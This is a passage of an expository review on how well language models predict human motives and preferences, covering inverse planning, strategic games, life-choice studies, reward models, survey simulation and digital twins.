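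People's choices correlated 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. The best model at predicting those choices, GPT-4-Turbo, reached a correlation of 0.64. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to the human choices when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

Calling the rule "rational" is slightly too strong, because someone who takes the certain $5 may simply dislike risk, which isn't an error. Someone who miscalculated could make the same choice, so the choice alone doesn't reveal the reason for it. This ambiguity is a more realistic version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem than the example of the perverse customer.

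Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference. Given 47 observations of someone choosing among sets of objects, GPT-4o had to work out what the person liked. Its answers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human observers, but the study did not compare them with what the choosers actually wanted. People tend to assume that others are more rational than they really are, and GPT-4o may have matched the observers partly by making the same mistake. For example, if a customer clicked on the first flight in a list without reading further, both GPT-4o and a human observer might conclude that the customer was keen on that flight.

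These models date from 2024, and newer ones may predict gambles better. Agreement with human observers varies a lot between tasks. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning, including reasoning about minds. They measured agreement by squaring the correlation between models' and people's average answers. The best models reached 0.59 on the experiments that used text, while one half of the human participants predicted the other half's averages at 0.93. For comparison, GPT-4o's correlation of 0.97 in the choice experiment is 0.94 when squared. Newer and larger models did better, but progress was much slower than on mathematics and coding.

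### Using what people say as well

The customer's words are evidence too. If someone writes "I can't miss this meeting", an observer no longer has to guess from clicks whether they preferred the early flight or chose it by accident. Liu and colleagues cite recent work that extends inverse planning to what people say as well as what they do.

Strictly speaking, the impossibility result still applies, because speech is also behaviour and a customer could describe the opposite of what they want. But the extra assumption, that people usually mean what they say about their plans, is modest, and everyone already relies on it in conversation.

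Words and actions tend to mislead in different ways, so it helps an assistant to have both. A customer may be too polite to complain about a layover but will still avoid it. But Morris and colleagues found that people can often report what mattered to them more accurately than an outsider can infer it from their choices. When the two conflict, the assistant at least knows that it has misunderstood something.

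Language models should also start with good priors about people's goals, because their training text describes many people pursuing ordinary ones. For example, without observing any travellers, a model can predict that people travelling on a Tuesday morning are often going to work.

### The Social Prediction Game

Inferring a motive such as greed can help an observer explain choices that look inconsistent. van Baar et al. (2021) studied this with the Social Prediction Game, in four studies with 501 participants. Participants predict each choice a player makes in a series of small games for money, and after each prediction they learn whether they were right.

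In each game, the player and an opponent both choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 10, and if both defect, each gets 5. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The values of S and T change from round to round.

A greedy player picks the option with the highest possible payoff, while a cautious player picks the one whose worst outcome is least bad. If S is 8 and T is 12, cooperating pays 10 or 8 and defecting pays 12 or 5. The greedy player defects, hoping for the 12, and the cautious player cooperates to get at least 8. If S is 2 and T is 8, cooperating pays 10 or 2 and defecting pays 8 or 5, so the greedy player cooperates and the cautious one defects.

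| Type of game | Payoffs | Greedy player | Cautious player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Game | S above 5, T below 10 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Snowdrift Game | S above 5, T above 10 | Defects | Cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | S below 5, T below 10 | Cooperates | Defects |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | S below 5, T above 10 | Defects | Defects |

Both players cooperate exactly half the time, so knowing how often they cooperate doesn't help. The participant has to work out the motive, or at least the pattern it produces.

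The game also includes players who do the reverse of what a greedy or cautious player would do. Their patterns are mathematically just as simple but don't match any common human motive. Vigil-Escalera, van Baar and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others' behavior*, gave the game to 127 people aged 10 to 20. Participants correctly predicted 74.5% of the greedy and cautious players' choices, but only 42.4% of the reversed players' choices. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the participants' expectations about people misled them. The reversed players closely resemble Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse customer, and the result suggests that people rule out such characters almost automatically.

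People's assumptions can also be too narrow. Vigil-Escalera and colleagues report that, according to the models fitted in the earlier study, 87% of adults considered greed as a possible motive but only 21% considered risk aversion. Risk-averse adults were more likely to think others were risk-averse too.

A predictor could match the score of 74.5% while ignoring the individual player. According to the table, the greedy and cautious players act alike in the Harmony Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and always differ in the other two games. The predictor would always predict cooperation in the Harmony Game and defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and make the same arbitrary guess every time in each of the other two. It would be right every time in the first two games and, averaged over the two players, half the time in the others, for a total of 75%.

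The other results are better evidence that people learn about the individual. The fixed predictor would get 25% right for the reversed players and therefore 50% over all four, whereas the young participants got 58.5%. Their predictions also became more accurate as the rounds went on, which could not happen with a predictor that ignored the player.

Van Baar and colleagues then tested whether people could apply what they had learned about a player's motive to a new game, the Inspection Game. The participant became an employer, and the player from the earlier rounds became an employee who could work or shirk. An employer can pay to inspect the employee, and can withhold the wage from one caught shirking. A greedy employee shirks for the highest possible payoff, and a cautious one works to avoid being caught. Participants were willing to pay about $20 to inspect the greedy player and about $15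 to inspect the cautious one, although they had never seen either as an employee. This shows that they carried over something they had learned about the players, though the difference is modest given that the greedy player always shirked and the cautious one always worked.

### Language models in the same games

*Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent open and closed models on both games. In the Social Prediction Game, the best models came close to human accuracy for players with human motives. But they didn't get more accurate over the rounds the way people do, and they didn't pick up the statistical patterns in a player's choices. In the Inspection Game, they failed to recognise the player's motive and apply it to the new situation.

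The fixed predictor would show the same combination, since it would match human accuracy, never improve, and have nothing to carry into the next game. The models may have been doing something similar, relying on what people typically do with such payoffs. Flat accuracy can't prove that, but it shows why accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a model has inferred a motive. Any study using this game should report the learning curve and the scores for the reversed players as well as accuracy.

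Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the models may lack reasoning capabilities, but that seems too broad a conclusion. A model can reason very well about a problem it is given and still not treat a player's past choices as evidence of what that player wants. This narrower failure would still matter in a booking assistant, which would make sensible guesses about a new customer but still be making the same guesses after the customer's tenth trip.

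### Playing against an opponent that adapts

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that some models do adapt. It compared 2,099 model runs with 251 people in two games against computer algorithms. The people thought they were playing against another person.

One was a different version of the inspection game, in which the participant plays the employee. In each of 150 rounds, the employee chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee wins by working when the employer inspects or by shirking when the employer doesn't. A win is worth 50 points, according to *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, which describes a game with the same choices. The algorithm playing the employer tracks how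 often the employee works, accounts for what the employee has probably come to expect, and adds some randomness.

Sohail and colleagues ran most of the models in two ways. They asked the model for a choice, and they separately asked it to predict the employer's choice, then used the action that would beat the predicted choice. They ran GPT-5 only the first way because it already reasons before answering.

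| Player | Average points per round, asked for a choice | Average points per round, predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not run |
| People | About 27 | Not run |

GPT-5 and the GPT-4.1 runs that predicted first did about as well as people, with no significant difference in either case. All the other models did worse.

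The comparison lacks a random baseline. An employee who flips a coin wins half the rounds whatever the employer does, and so averages 25 points. People averaged only about two points more than that. Three of the models scored far below 25 when simply asked for a choice, at least two of them because they hardly varied their play. GPT-4.1 worked in about 5% of rounds and DeepSeek in about 1%, so they kept shirking while the employer kept inspecting.

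Much of the gain from predicting first therefore came from breaking this habit. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, yet its average rose by seven points, to almost exactly the coin's score. Gemini's predictions were significantly worse than chance, and its average still rose by eight points. GPT-4.1 was the only model that predicted the employer better than chance, and the only one that went from scoring below the coin to scoring above it.

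Sohail and colleagues also tried to work out how each player was reasoning by fitting several mathematical models to the players' choices. In the simplest model, the player repeats whatever has worked before. In a more sophisticated one, the player tracks how often the employer inspects. In the most sophisticated, the player also considers how their own choices will change what the employer does next. This last model best fitted the choices of people, of GPT-5, and of GPT-4.1 in the runs where it made a prediction before choosing.

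That is suggestive, but it is again an inverse inference, from a language model's behaviour to its reasoning, and different processes can produce the same choices. The fit for GPT-5 was also imperfect. Simulated players based on it switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 itself switched in 53%.

### Beating people at rock-paper-scissors

The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win, minus one for a loss and none for a tie. Sohail and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z for the language models, because the models tend to favour certain words. Each opponent played 40 rounds at one of three levels of sophistication.

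At the lowest level, the opponent doesn't reason about the player. One level up, it predicts the player's next move from past ones. If the player has thrown a lot of rock, it throws paper, so the player should throw scissors. At the top level, the opponent expects the player to be tracking its moves. If it has thrown a lot of rock itself, it expects paper and throws scissors, so the player should throw rock.

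GPT-5 outscored people against all three opponents. Its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell slightly. DeepSeek scored lower than people overall, and its scores fell steeply against the more sophisticated opponents. Telling it to predict first made that fall less steep but didn't raise its overall score.

Sohail and colleagues estimated what each player believed about the opponent's level by fitting another model to the moves. By the end of a block, GPT-5's estimated beliefs were more accurate than people's at every level. This accuracy could explain GPT-5's success, but the data only weakly support that explanation. Players who more often chose moves suited to the opponent's level didn't score significantly higher in any group after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

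The comparison also favours the language models. They saw a list of the last ten rounds before every move and had no time limit, whereas people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that people should have had the same list. GPT-5 clearly found and used the patterns in its opponents' play, but people might have found them too if they had had the list and more time.

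### Reconciling the two sets of results

Shrestha and colleagues found that models didn't learn from a player's choices, while Sohail and colleagues found that at least one did. Both findings can be right, because results for one set of models don't necessarily apply to another. Even within Sohail's study, models differed greatly, with GPT-5 and DeepSeek moving in opposite directions as the opponents improved.

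The opponents differ as well. In the Social Prediction Game as van Baar and colleagues designed it, the player is a program that acts out a human motive and doesn't react to the participant. The opponents in Sohail's games are programs designed to compete, and most of them do react to the participant. They choose their moves by a rule based on past moves, which a system that sees the last ten moves is well placed to detect. It might not do as well against people, who get bored, change their minds or play a favourite move for no reason.

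More importantly, the two studies test different inferences. In rock-paper-scissors, participants already know that the opponent wants to win, and only have to work out the opponent's strategy. In the Social Prediction Game, they have to work out what the player wants, and they can't just continue a sequence of moves because the payoffs change every round. GPT-5's success is therefore good evidence that it can adapt to an opponent's strategy, but little evidence about whether it could identify an unfamiliar person's motive.

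Older models had trouble with both kinds of task. *Position* (2024), by Riemer and colleagues, found that prominent open models adapted poorly to new partners in repeated games. *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?* (2025), by Moore, Cooper and colleagues, tested whether people and OpenAI's o1-preview could infer someone's beliefs and desires to persuade them to act differently. People scored 11% higher than the model.

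A booking assistant's task is more like the Social Prediction Game than rock-paper-scissors. The customer isn't trying to outwit it, prices and timetables differ for every trip, and the assistant doesn't know what the customer cares about. Someone who takes the cheapest flight in July and the fastest in September may look erratic in a list of past bookings, but both choices make sense if an employer paid for the September trip.

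## Predicting what people in general prefer

A booking assistant with no record of a customer's past trips has to start from what most travellers want. Guesses about most people are easier to check than guesses about one person's motives, because a researcher can ask a few thousand people and count the answers. Language models can be good at predicting what most people prefer. In one careful study, a model's choices predicted people's choices better than other people's choices did.

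### Choosing between two lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to 2,907 Americans and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. In one sample pair, the first person was a folk musician who toured with her brothers, never married, earned $83,000 a year and died of meningitis at 73. The second had a happy marriage, a stressful but meaningful job, a household income of $124,000 and a failed adoption, and died of cancer at 79. GPT-5.4 picked the second life in all four sample runs.

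The researchers started with 28 basic stories and randomly varied the income, the age at death (60 to 90) and the year of birth. Some versions added a sentence about hardship at work or good health. This produced 21,270 different pairs. Each person judged six pairs, and most came back about four weeks later to judge another six, including one they had seen before. GPT-5.4 was told only to answer as an adult American. It judged the same pairs twice, once answering immediately with a single letter and once reasoning first.

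The human results were still unpublished when the researchers ran the model, so it couldn't have memorised them. Protein researchers run a blind contest with the same precaution.

| Whose choices | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 0.33 | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| A person and the same person four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

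In this study, the correlation is simply the percentage of matching choices minus the percentage of differing ones, so 61% minus 39% gives 0.22.

The first row compares what two people wanted for themselves, and neither was trying to guess the other's choice. Someone who was trying might do much better than 0.22, but the study didn't test that, so the results don't show that GPT-5.4 understands people better than other people do.

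### Separating noise, disagreement and accuracy

A model's choice can differ from a person's because the person answered carelessly or has unusual tastes, or because the model is wrong about what people like. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated the size of each effect from the correlations.

They first estimated noise in the same way as for the score ceiling. The correlation between a person's two answers is 0.489, and its square root is 0.70, so people answered randomly about 30% of the time. GPT-5.4 is more consistent. Its repeated answers correlate at 0.83 without reasoning and 0.88 with it, so by the same calculation about 9% and 6% of its answers are random.

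Next came disagreement. If everyone had the same tastes, two people would agree as often as one person does with himself or herself. They agree less often, so tastes must differ. The researchers assumed that the share of people who truly prefer the first story varies from pair to pair according to a symmetric beta distribution, a curve with one adjustable number, θ:

θ = (0.489 − 0.217) / (2 × 0.217) ≈ 0.6

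If θ were 1, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 would be equally common. At 0.6, lopsided splits are more common than even ones, and on an average pair, about 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% the other. Because some answers are random, the answers split about 71% to 29%.

A model that knows nothing about an individual can still predict their choice better than another person's choice would, by picking what most people prefer. Suppose tastes split 80–20 and nobody answers randomly. Two randomly chosen people will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a predictor that always picks the majority's favourite will match 80% of people.

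The last step estimates how often GPT-5.4 knows what the majority prefers. The researchers assumed that with probability λ the model works out which story the majority truly prefers and picks it, and that otherwise it picks one by coin flip. It then gives a random answer some of the time anyway. This leads to:

correlation with people = λ × √0.489 × √0.832 × (0.796 − 0.204)

The two square roots account for noise in people's answers and in the model's, and the bracket is the majority's average lead over the minority. If λ were 1, the correlation would be 0.38. GPT-5.4's correlation was 0.326 when it answered immediately, so λ is 0.326 / 0.38, or about 86%. With reasoning, λ is 92%.

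The coin flip also lands on the majority's favourite half the time, so under the paper's assumptions GPT-5.4's underlying choice matches the majority on about 93% of pairs without reasoning and 96% with it. But each estimate of λ has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the data are compatible with values of λ from roughly 65% to 100%.

The calculation also assumes that the model is as likely to miss an obvious favourite as a narrow one. If it mostly fails on close pairs, which seems more plausible, the estimates are too high, because picking the wrong side of a 52–48 split hardly lowers the correlation.

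### Where GPT-5.4's choices differed from people's

A model can agree with the majority about which life is better without weighing the parts of that life as people do. Abdel Haq and colleagues measured how strongly each feature of the stories affected choices. In this table, 1 means that a feature affected GPT-5.4's choices as strongly as people's, and a negative number means that it affected them in the opposite direction.

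| Feature | Answering immediately | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Longer life | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Good health | 4.69 | 3.59 |
| Later year of birth | 2.37 | 0.66 |
| Which story came first | −5.15 | 1.68 |

Some of the larger numbers reflect GPT-5.4's greater consistency, because randomness in answers shrinks every measured effect. Dividing each effect by the effect of income corrects for this and gives the rate at which someone would trade income for something else. If people would give up 10% of their income for a certain number of extra years, GPT-5.4's answers imply giving up about 14% when it answers immediately and 21% when it reasons first. Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at estimating this trade-off. The researchers suggest that reasoning leads the model to focus on the most striking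 parts of a story, while people make such trade-offs more intuitively.

The figures for good health are less certain. GPT-5.4 clearly responded to that sentence, but people's response was too weak to distinguish from zero, so the ratio between the two could be almost any number.

The order of the stories is a more serious problem because it has nothing to do with the lives in them. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its order bias was about five times as strong as people's and in the opposite direction. A company that used the model to compare two products could easily mistake this bias for a preference, unless it asked about each pair in both orders.

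GPT-5.4 did much better on the parts of the stories that the researchers didn't vary, such as the career, the family and the hobbies. The researchers estimated how much income each of the 28 basic stories was worth, first from people's answers and then from the model's. The estimates from the model's answers explained 84% of the variation in the estimates from people's answers when the model answered immediately, and 58% when it reasoned first.

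The study did not test a simple regression as a rival predictor, one of the baselines described earlier. However, the researchers fitted a regression to the human choices for another purpose, and it explained 20% of the variation in those choices. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, higher than GPT-5.4's 0.36. The comparison is a bit unfair to GPT-5.4, because the regression can give a graded prediction and was fitted to the same choices. But its main advantage was access to almost 30,000 human answers, which GPT-5.4 did not have. A language model is therefore most useful when nobody has collected such data yet.

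The researchers say they can't establish whether a model can reveal what a particular individual prefers. They gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as money, risk and long life. With all this information, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered immediately, but fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first.

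### Reward models

AI developers also need to predict what people in general prefer, because people can't rate the millions of answers that an assistant produces during training. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they pick.

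The usual way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose the flight customer's message has two possible replies, and the reward model gives the apologetic one a score of 3 and the brisk one a score of 2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the apology. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores would give 50%. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. The formula researchers use to infer goals from imperfect choices reduces to this one when there are two options and β is 1.

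Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable. If a rater picks the brisk reply, which had only a 27% chance of being chosen, training raises its score and lowers the other reply's score. The adjustment is bigger when the choice was less probable.

The formula can represent how much raters disagree, but not which raters hold which view. If 73% of raters like apologies and 27% hate them, a score difference of 1 between replies with and without an apology fits the ratings perfectly. An assistant trained to get the highest score will learn to apologise to everyone, including the 27% who hate it.

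A reward model's accuracy is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. *DualEval (2026)* measured this on pairs of answers where people clearly preferred one. A proprietary reward model was right on 74% of general requests, 74% of coding requests and 88% of mathematics requests. A public one was right on 60%, 57% and 71%. Both did best in mathematics, probably because raters can often see that one answer is wrong. Small differences mean little because each category had fewer than 400 pairs.

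Scores differ widely on other tests. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, the first benchmark of this kind, but only 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench. RewardBench had become too easy, and flaws in it may have favoured some models. Its replacement, *RewardBench 2* (2025), measures whether a model picks the correct answer, not whether it agrees with people's preferences. A high score on a correctness test like this is weak evidence that a reward model can predict what people prefer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, although some of the drop may come from having more than two answers to choose from.

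People don't fully agree on which answer is better either. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), raters who ranked long research reports agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their differences. The second figure overstates how often independent raters agree, as the corresponding figure did for research proposals in *TASTE*. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), raters who couldn't see each other's choices agreed about 80% of the time on answers to legal questions.

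A reward model can beat these agreement rates just by learning what most raters prefer. As in the life-story example, its accuracy may reach 80% when raters agree with each other 68% of the time.

### Predicting how a group will split

A travel company may want to know what share of its customers prefers each option, not just which option is most popular. If 55% want the direct flight and 45% the cheaper one, it should probably offer both, but not if the split is 95–5.

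Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on predicting such splits. They combined 20 sets of data on human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes, from people in more than 130 countries. The score compares a model's prediction with a guess that every answer is equally common:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of the even guess)

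The error is the percentage of people a prediction puts under the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of people say yes, 30% say no and 10% are unsure. An even guess of a third each has an error of 26.7%. A model that predicts 70%, 20% and 10% has put 10% of people in the wrong place, so it scores 100 × (1 − 10 / 26.7), or about 63. (The published scores use the even guess's average error across each dataset, to avoid dividing by zero when people really do split evenly.)

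Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 34.5. Ten models scored below zero, which is worse than the even guess. More reasoning didn't help, and Claude's score fell to 39.5 when it could reason at length.

Results depended heavily on the subject. Claude scored 67 on a set of American opinion questions but only 5.5 on choices between gambles, which fits the earlier finding that models predict people will act more rationally than they do. It scored below zero at predicting which jokes people find funny. It scored 71 on one set of moral dilemmas and −38 on another, so a good score on one test is weak evidence of a good score on another, even within the same subject.

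Across eight models, scores correlated at 0.94 with a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, but only at 0.48 with a test of advanced mathematics. Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

All these models are now old. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), from November, still gives 40.8 as the benchmark's best score, possibly because newer models haven't been tested on it.

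In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on economic games and personality surveys. Claude Opus 5 came closest to people's average answers, with a typical error of about a quarter of the human standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). But its predictions varied only 53% as much as people's answers. For the other leading general models, this figure was between 54% and 70%. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, reached 93%, but it was much worse at predicting individuals.

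The training that turns a model into an assistant probably causes some of this. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after such training, which raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agrees. The benefit shrank steadily as opinion became more divided. It disappeared at a level of disagreement roughly equivalent to a 76–24 split on a yes-or-no question, and beyond that the training lowered scores. Assistants learn to give the single best answer, which is unhelpful when the task is to describe a disagreement.

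Too little variety in a model's answers can also make an effect look much bigger than it is. Researchers often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation. If a friendlier message raises satisfaction by half a point and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the effect is 0.5. If a model predicts the same half point but a standard deviation of 0.25, the calculated effect is 2. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) found average errors of 1.3 to 3.9 on this scale for leading general models. Their model, Chiron, was trained on simulated answers with realistic variety and had an average error of 0.22 on studies it hadn't seen.

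### Why averages are easier

One person's answer includes a lot of chance, which largely cancels out in an average, so the average is a much steadier target to predict. With 10,000 people, the random part of the average is a hundredth as large as it is for one person. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, randomly split European survey samples in half and found that the two halves' country averages typically correlated at 0.98. In the life-story study, which used different questions, a single person's two answers correlated at only 0.49.

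Training text also helps models predict averages more than individual preferences, because a model can learn from thousands of complaints that most travellers dislike layovers without knowing anything about the people who wrote them. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) similarly attributes models' success with averages to group patterns that a few regularities can summarise, and warns against taking that success as evidence that models faithfully represent how individuals think.

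Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested how well four models predicted the answers of both populations and individuals in a large American survey. When asked for percentages across the whole population, the models came close to the real results. But when predicting one person's answer from facts such as age, education and politics, none did better than a table of what people with those characteristics usually say. The table was right 59% of the time, and a simple regression 62%. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the table was right 39% of the time and the best model 28%.

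Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that a model makes about everyone. If it overestimates what each simulated traveller would pay for a direct flight by $20, the average will be $20 too high even with a million travellers. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that larger simulated groups gave steadier results but not less biased ones. Better guesses about individuals don't always improve the group estimate either. On a question about immigration, giving a model more facts about each person made its individual guesses more accurate, but its overestimate of the share of people who would answer "quite good" rose from 4 to 13 percentage points.

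### Whose preferences a model predicts best

The life-story study tested only Americans, about whom models are trained on a great deal of text. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with survey answers from 59 countries and found the predictions more accurate for wealthier and more technologically advanced countries. Asking in the local language usually helped, but not for every model. Training on human preferences did not systematically improve accuracy or make it more equal between countries.

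When no country is specified, models tend to give Western answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that when researchers ask models for the answers of a "typical person", the results resemble those of Catholic European countries. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found a Western tendency even in models from Chinese developers. It suggests that this tendency may result partly from the usual test, which consists of ten survey questions in English, and not only from the training text.

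Telling a model which country people live in helps it predict their survey answers, but the model may then apply one assumption to everybody there. Wang had two small open models answer 42 questions as survey respondents from 30 European countries. When the prompts gave only age, birth year and gender, the models' country averages had a typical correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, and further personal details brought no consistent improvement. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries gave more accurate levels than any version of the models. Larger models might do better, but it would be worth comparing their estimates with that average before using them.

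The same problem can affect advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave three leading models personal dilemmas from people in ten countries. Compared with local survey answers, the advice put too much weight on the individual's own wishes and too little on family or community, most of all in Nigeria. In Japan it put too little weight on the individual's wishes, apparently because the models relied on an old stereotype. Advice differs from prediction, since a model might recommend something even if it could correctly predict that most Nigerians would disagree. But someone who asks for advice probably can't tell whether the answer is a recommendation or a prediction of what people around them would favor.

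Accuracy varies within countries too. Hu and colleagues found that, on questions where groups differ, scores fell by about 10 points when models predicted the answers of people with a particular level of religious practice, and by 1 or 2 points when they predicted the answers of people of a particular age group or gender.

Models often exaggerate how much groups of people differ. In the American survey that Chen and colleagues used, people's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. When the researchers used the models to find which group felt most strongly about an issue, they got the wrong group in about half of the American cases. A travel company that asked a model which age group most wants direct flights could get a confident answer and advertise to the wrong people.

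## Predicting what one particular person prefers

Most travellers dislike layovers, but the flight customer might accept one to save $80. To predict that, a model needs information about the customer. A few personal details barely helped GPT-5.4 in the life-story study. Other researchers have given models far more, including hundreds of survey answers or a two-hour interview for each person, and their results look impressive on some measures and poor on others.

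### Making a digital twin

In this field, a digital twin is a language model that answers new questions as one real person would. Usually the model needs no extra training. A researcher puts the person's earlier answers into the prompt, adds a new question and tells the model to answer as that person. For the flight customer, the prompt might contain 30 past bookings and a satisfaction survey, followed by "Would you pay $80 more for the direct flight?" The underlying model is the same for every customer, so any real difference between two twins must come from the prompt.

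Simile, a startup that grew out of one of the studies below, raised $100 million from investors in February 2026 to pursue this idea.

The best public data for making digital twins come from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions each. More than half were from personality tests. The rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, attitudes to money and risk, common errors of judgement, and prices. People took almost two and a half hours on average to answer them all.

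### Testing twins on 164 new outcomes

In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) invited the same people back for 19 new studies and put the same questions to their twins. The studies included 1,784 people and measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a particular job or share a particular article. The researchers registered the studies and outcomes in advance, so they couldn't pick flattering ones afterwards. Some of the material was unpublished, so the model, GPT-4.1, was unlikely to have been trained on the questions.

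Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's:

accuracy = 1 − (size of the error / range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is 1 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome.

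| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers made the model only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than knowing nothing about the person. The difference between the full twins and the demographic version could easily be chance. The correlation did improve, though 0.197 is still low. (A model that knows nothing about anyone can still have a correlation slightly above zero, probably because different people saw different versions of some questions.)

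The score ceiling in the life-story study was about 0.70. If these questions were as noisy as the ones in that study, the twins scored less than a third of that ceiling.

The twins do better when compared with a standard machine-learning program. In an earlier version of the study, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) trained such a program on the same background information plus some people's answers to the new question. The program needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650 its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins had seen nobody's answers to the new question, so they could be useful to a company that wants a rough idea of how its customers will react to something no one has asked them about.

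The twins are less useful for estimating an average. Their average was about a third of a standard deviation from the real one on a typical outcome. The researchers calculated that asking ten people would have been about as good.

### How both figures can be true

Suppose six customers rate the importance of a direct flight as 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 out of 7. A predictor that guesses 5 for everyone is off by one point on average, so it is 83.3% accurate. But its identical guesses don't show which customers care most about direct flights, and Peng and colleagues would count its correlation as zero.

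A predictor whose guesses were all exactly two points too low would be only 66.7% accurate, but its correlation would be 1. A company deciding whom to offer an upgrade would be much better off with that predictor.

A modest ability to tell people apart also has very little effect on accuracy. If a predictor's correlation with the answers is r and it scales its guesses as well as possible, then:

typical error = √(1 − r²) × typical error of guessing the average for everyone

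At a correlation of 0.2, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only 2% smaller than if the predictor had ignored differences between individuals. It is 13% smaller at 0.5 and 40% smaller at 0.8.

For one of the 164 outcomes, a measure of feeling a lack of control, replacing the demographic description with the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%. That small gain in accuracy means the average error fell by about a seventh.

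Accuracy figures like these also have a narrow useful range. On a different set of questions, people from the same panel repeated their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. Random answers scored 62.9%, so a twin's 75% is roughly in the middle of the range.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways the twins misrepresented people. They looked for these after seeing the disappointing results, so the evidence is weaker than for the registered tests. Much of it, however, fits what other researchers have found.

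The first distortion, insufficient individuation, is that the twins are too much alike. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A likely reason is that the personal information doesn't move each twin far enough from the model's default answer.

The second is stereotyping. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman instead of the particular woman it is supposed to represent. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that in a test by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, simulated survey respondents similarly exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. Stereotyping is compatible with twins being too much alike, since simulated women can be too similar to one another and too different from simulated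 men.

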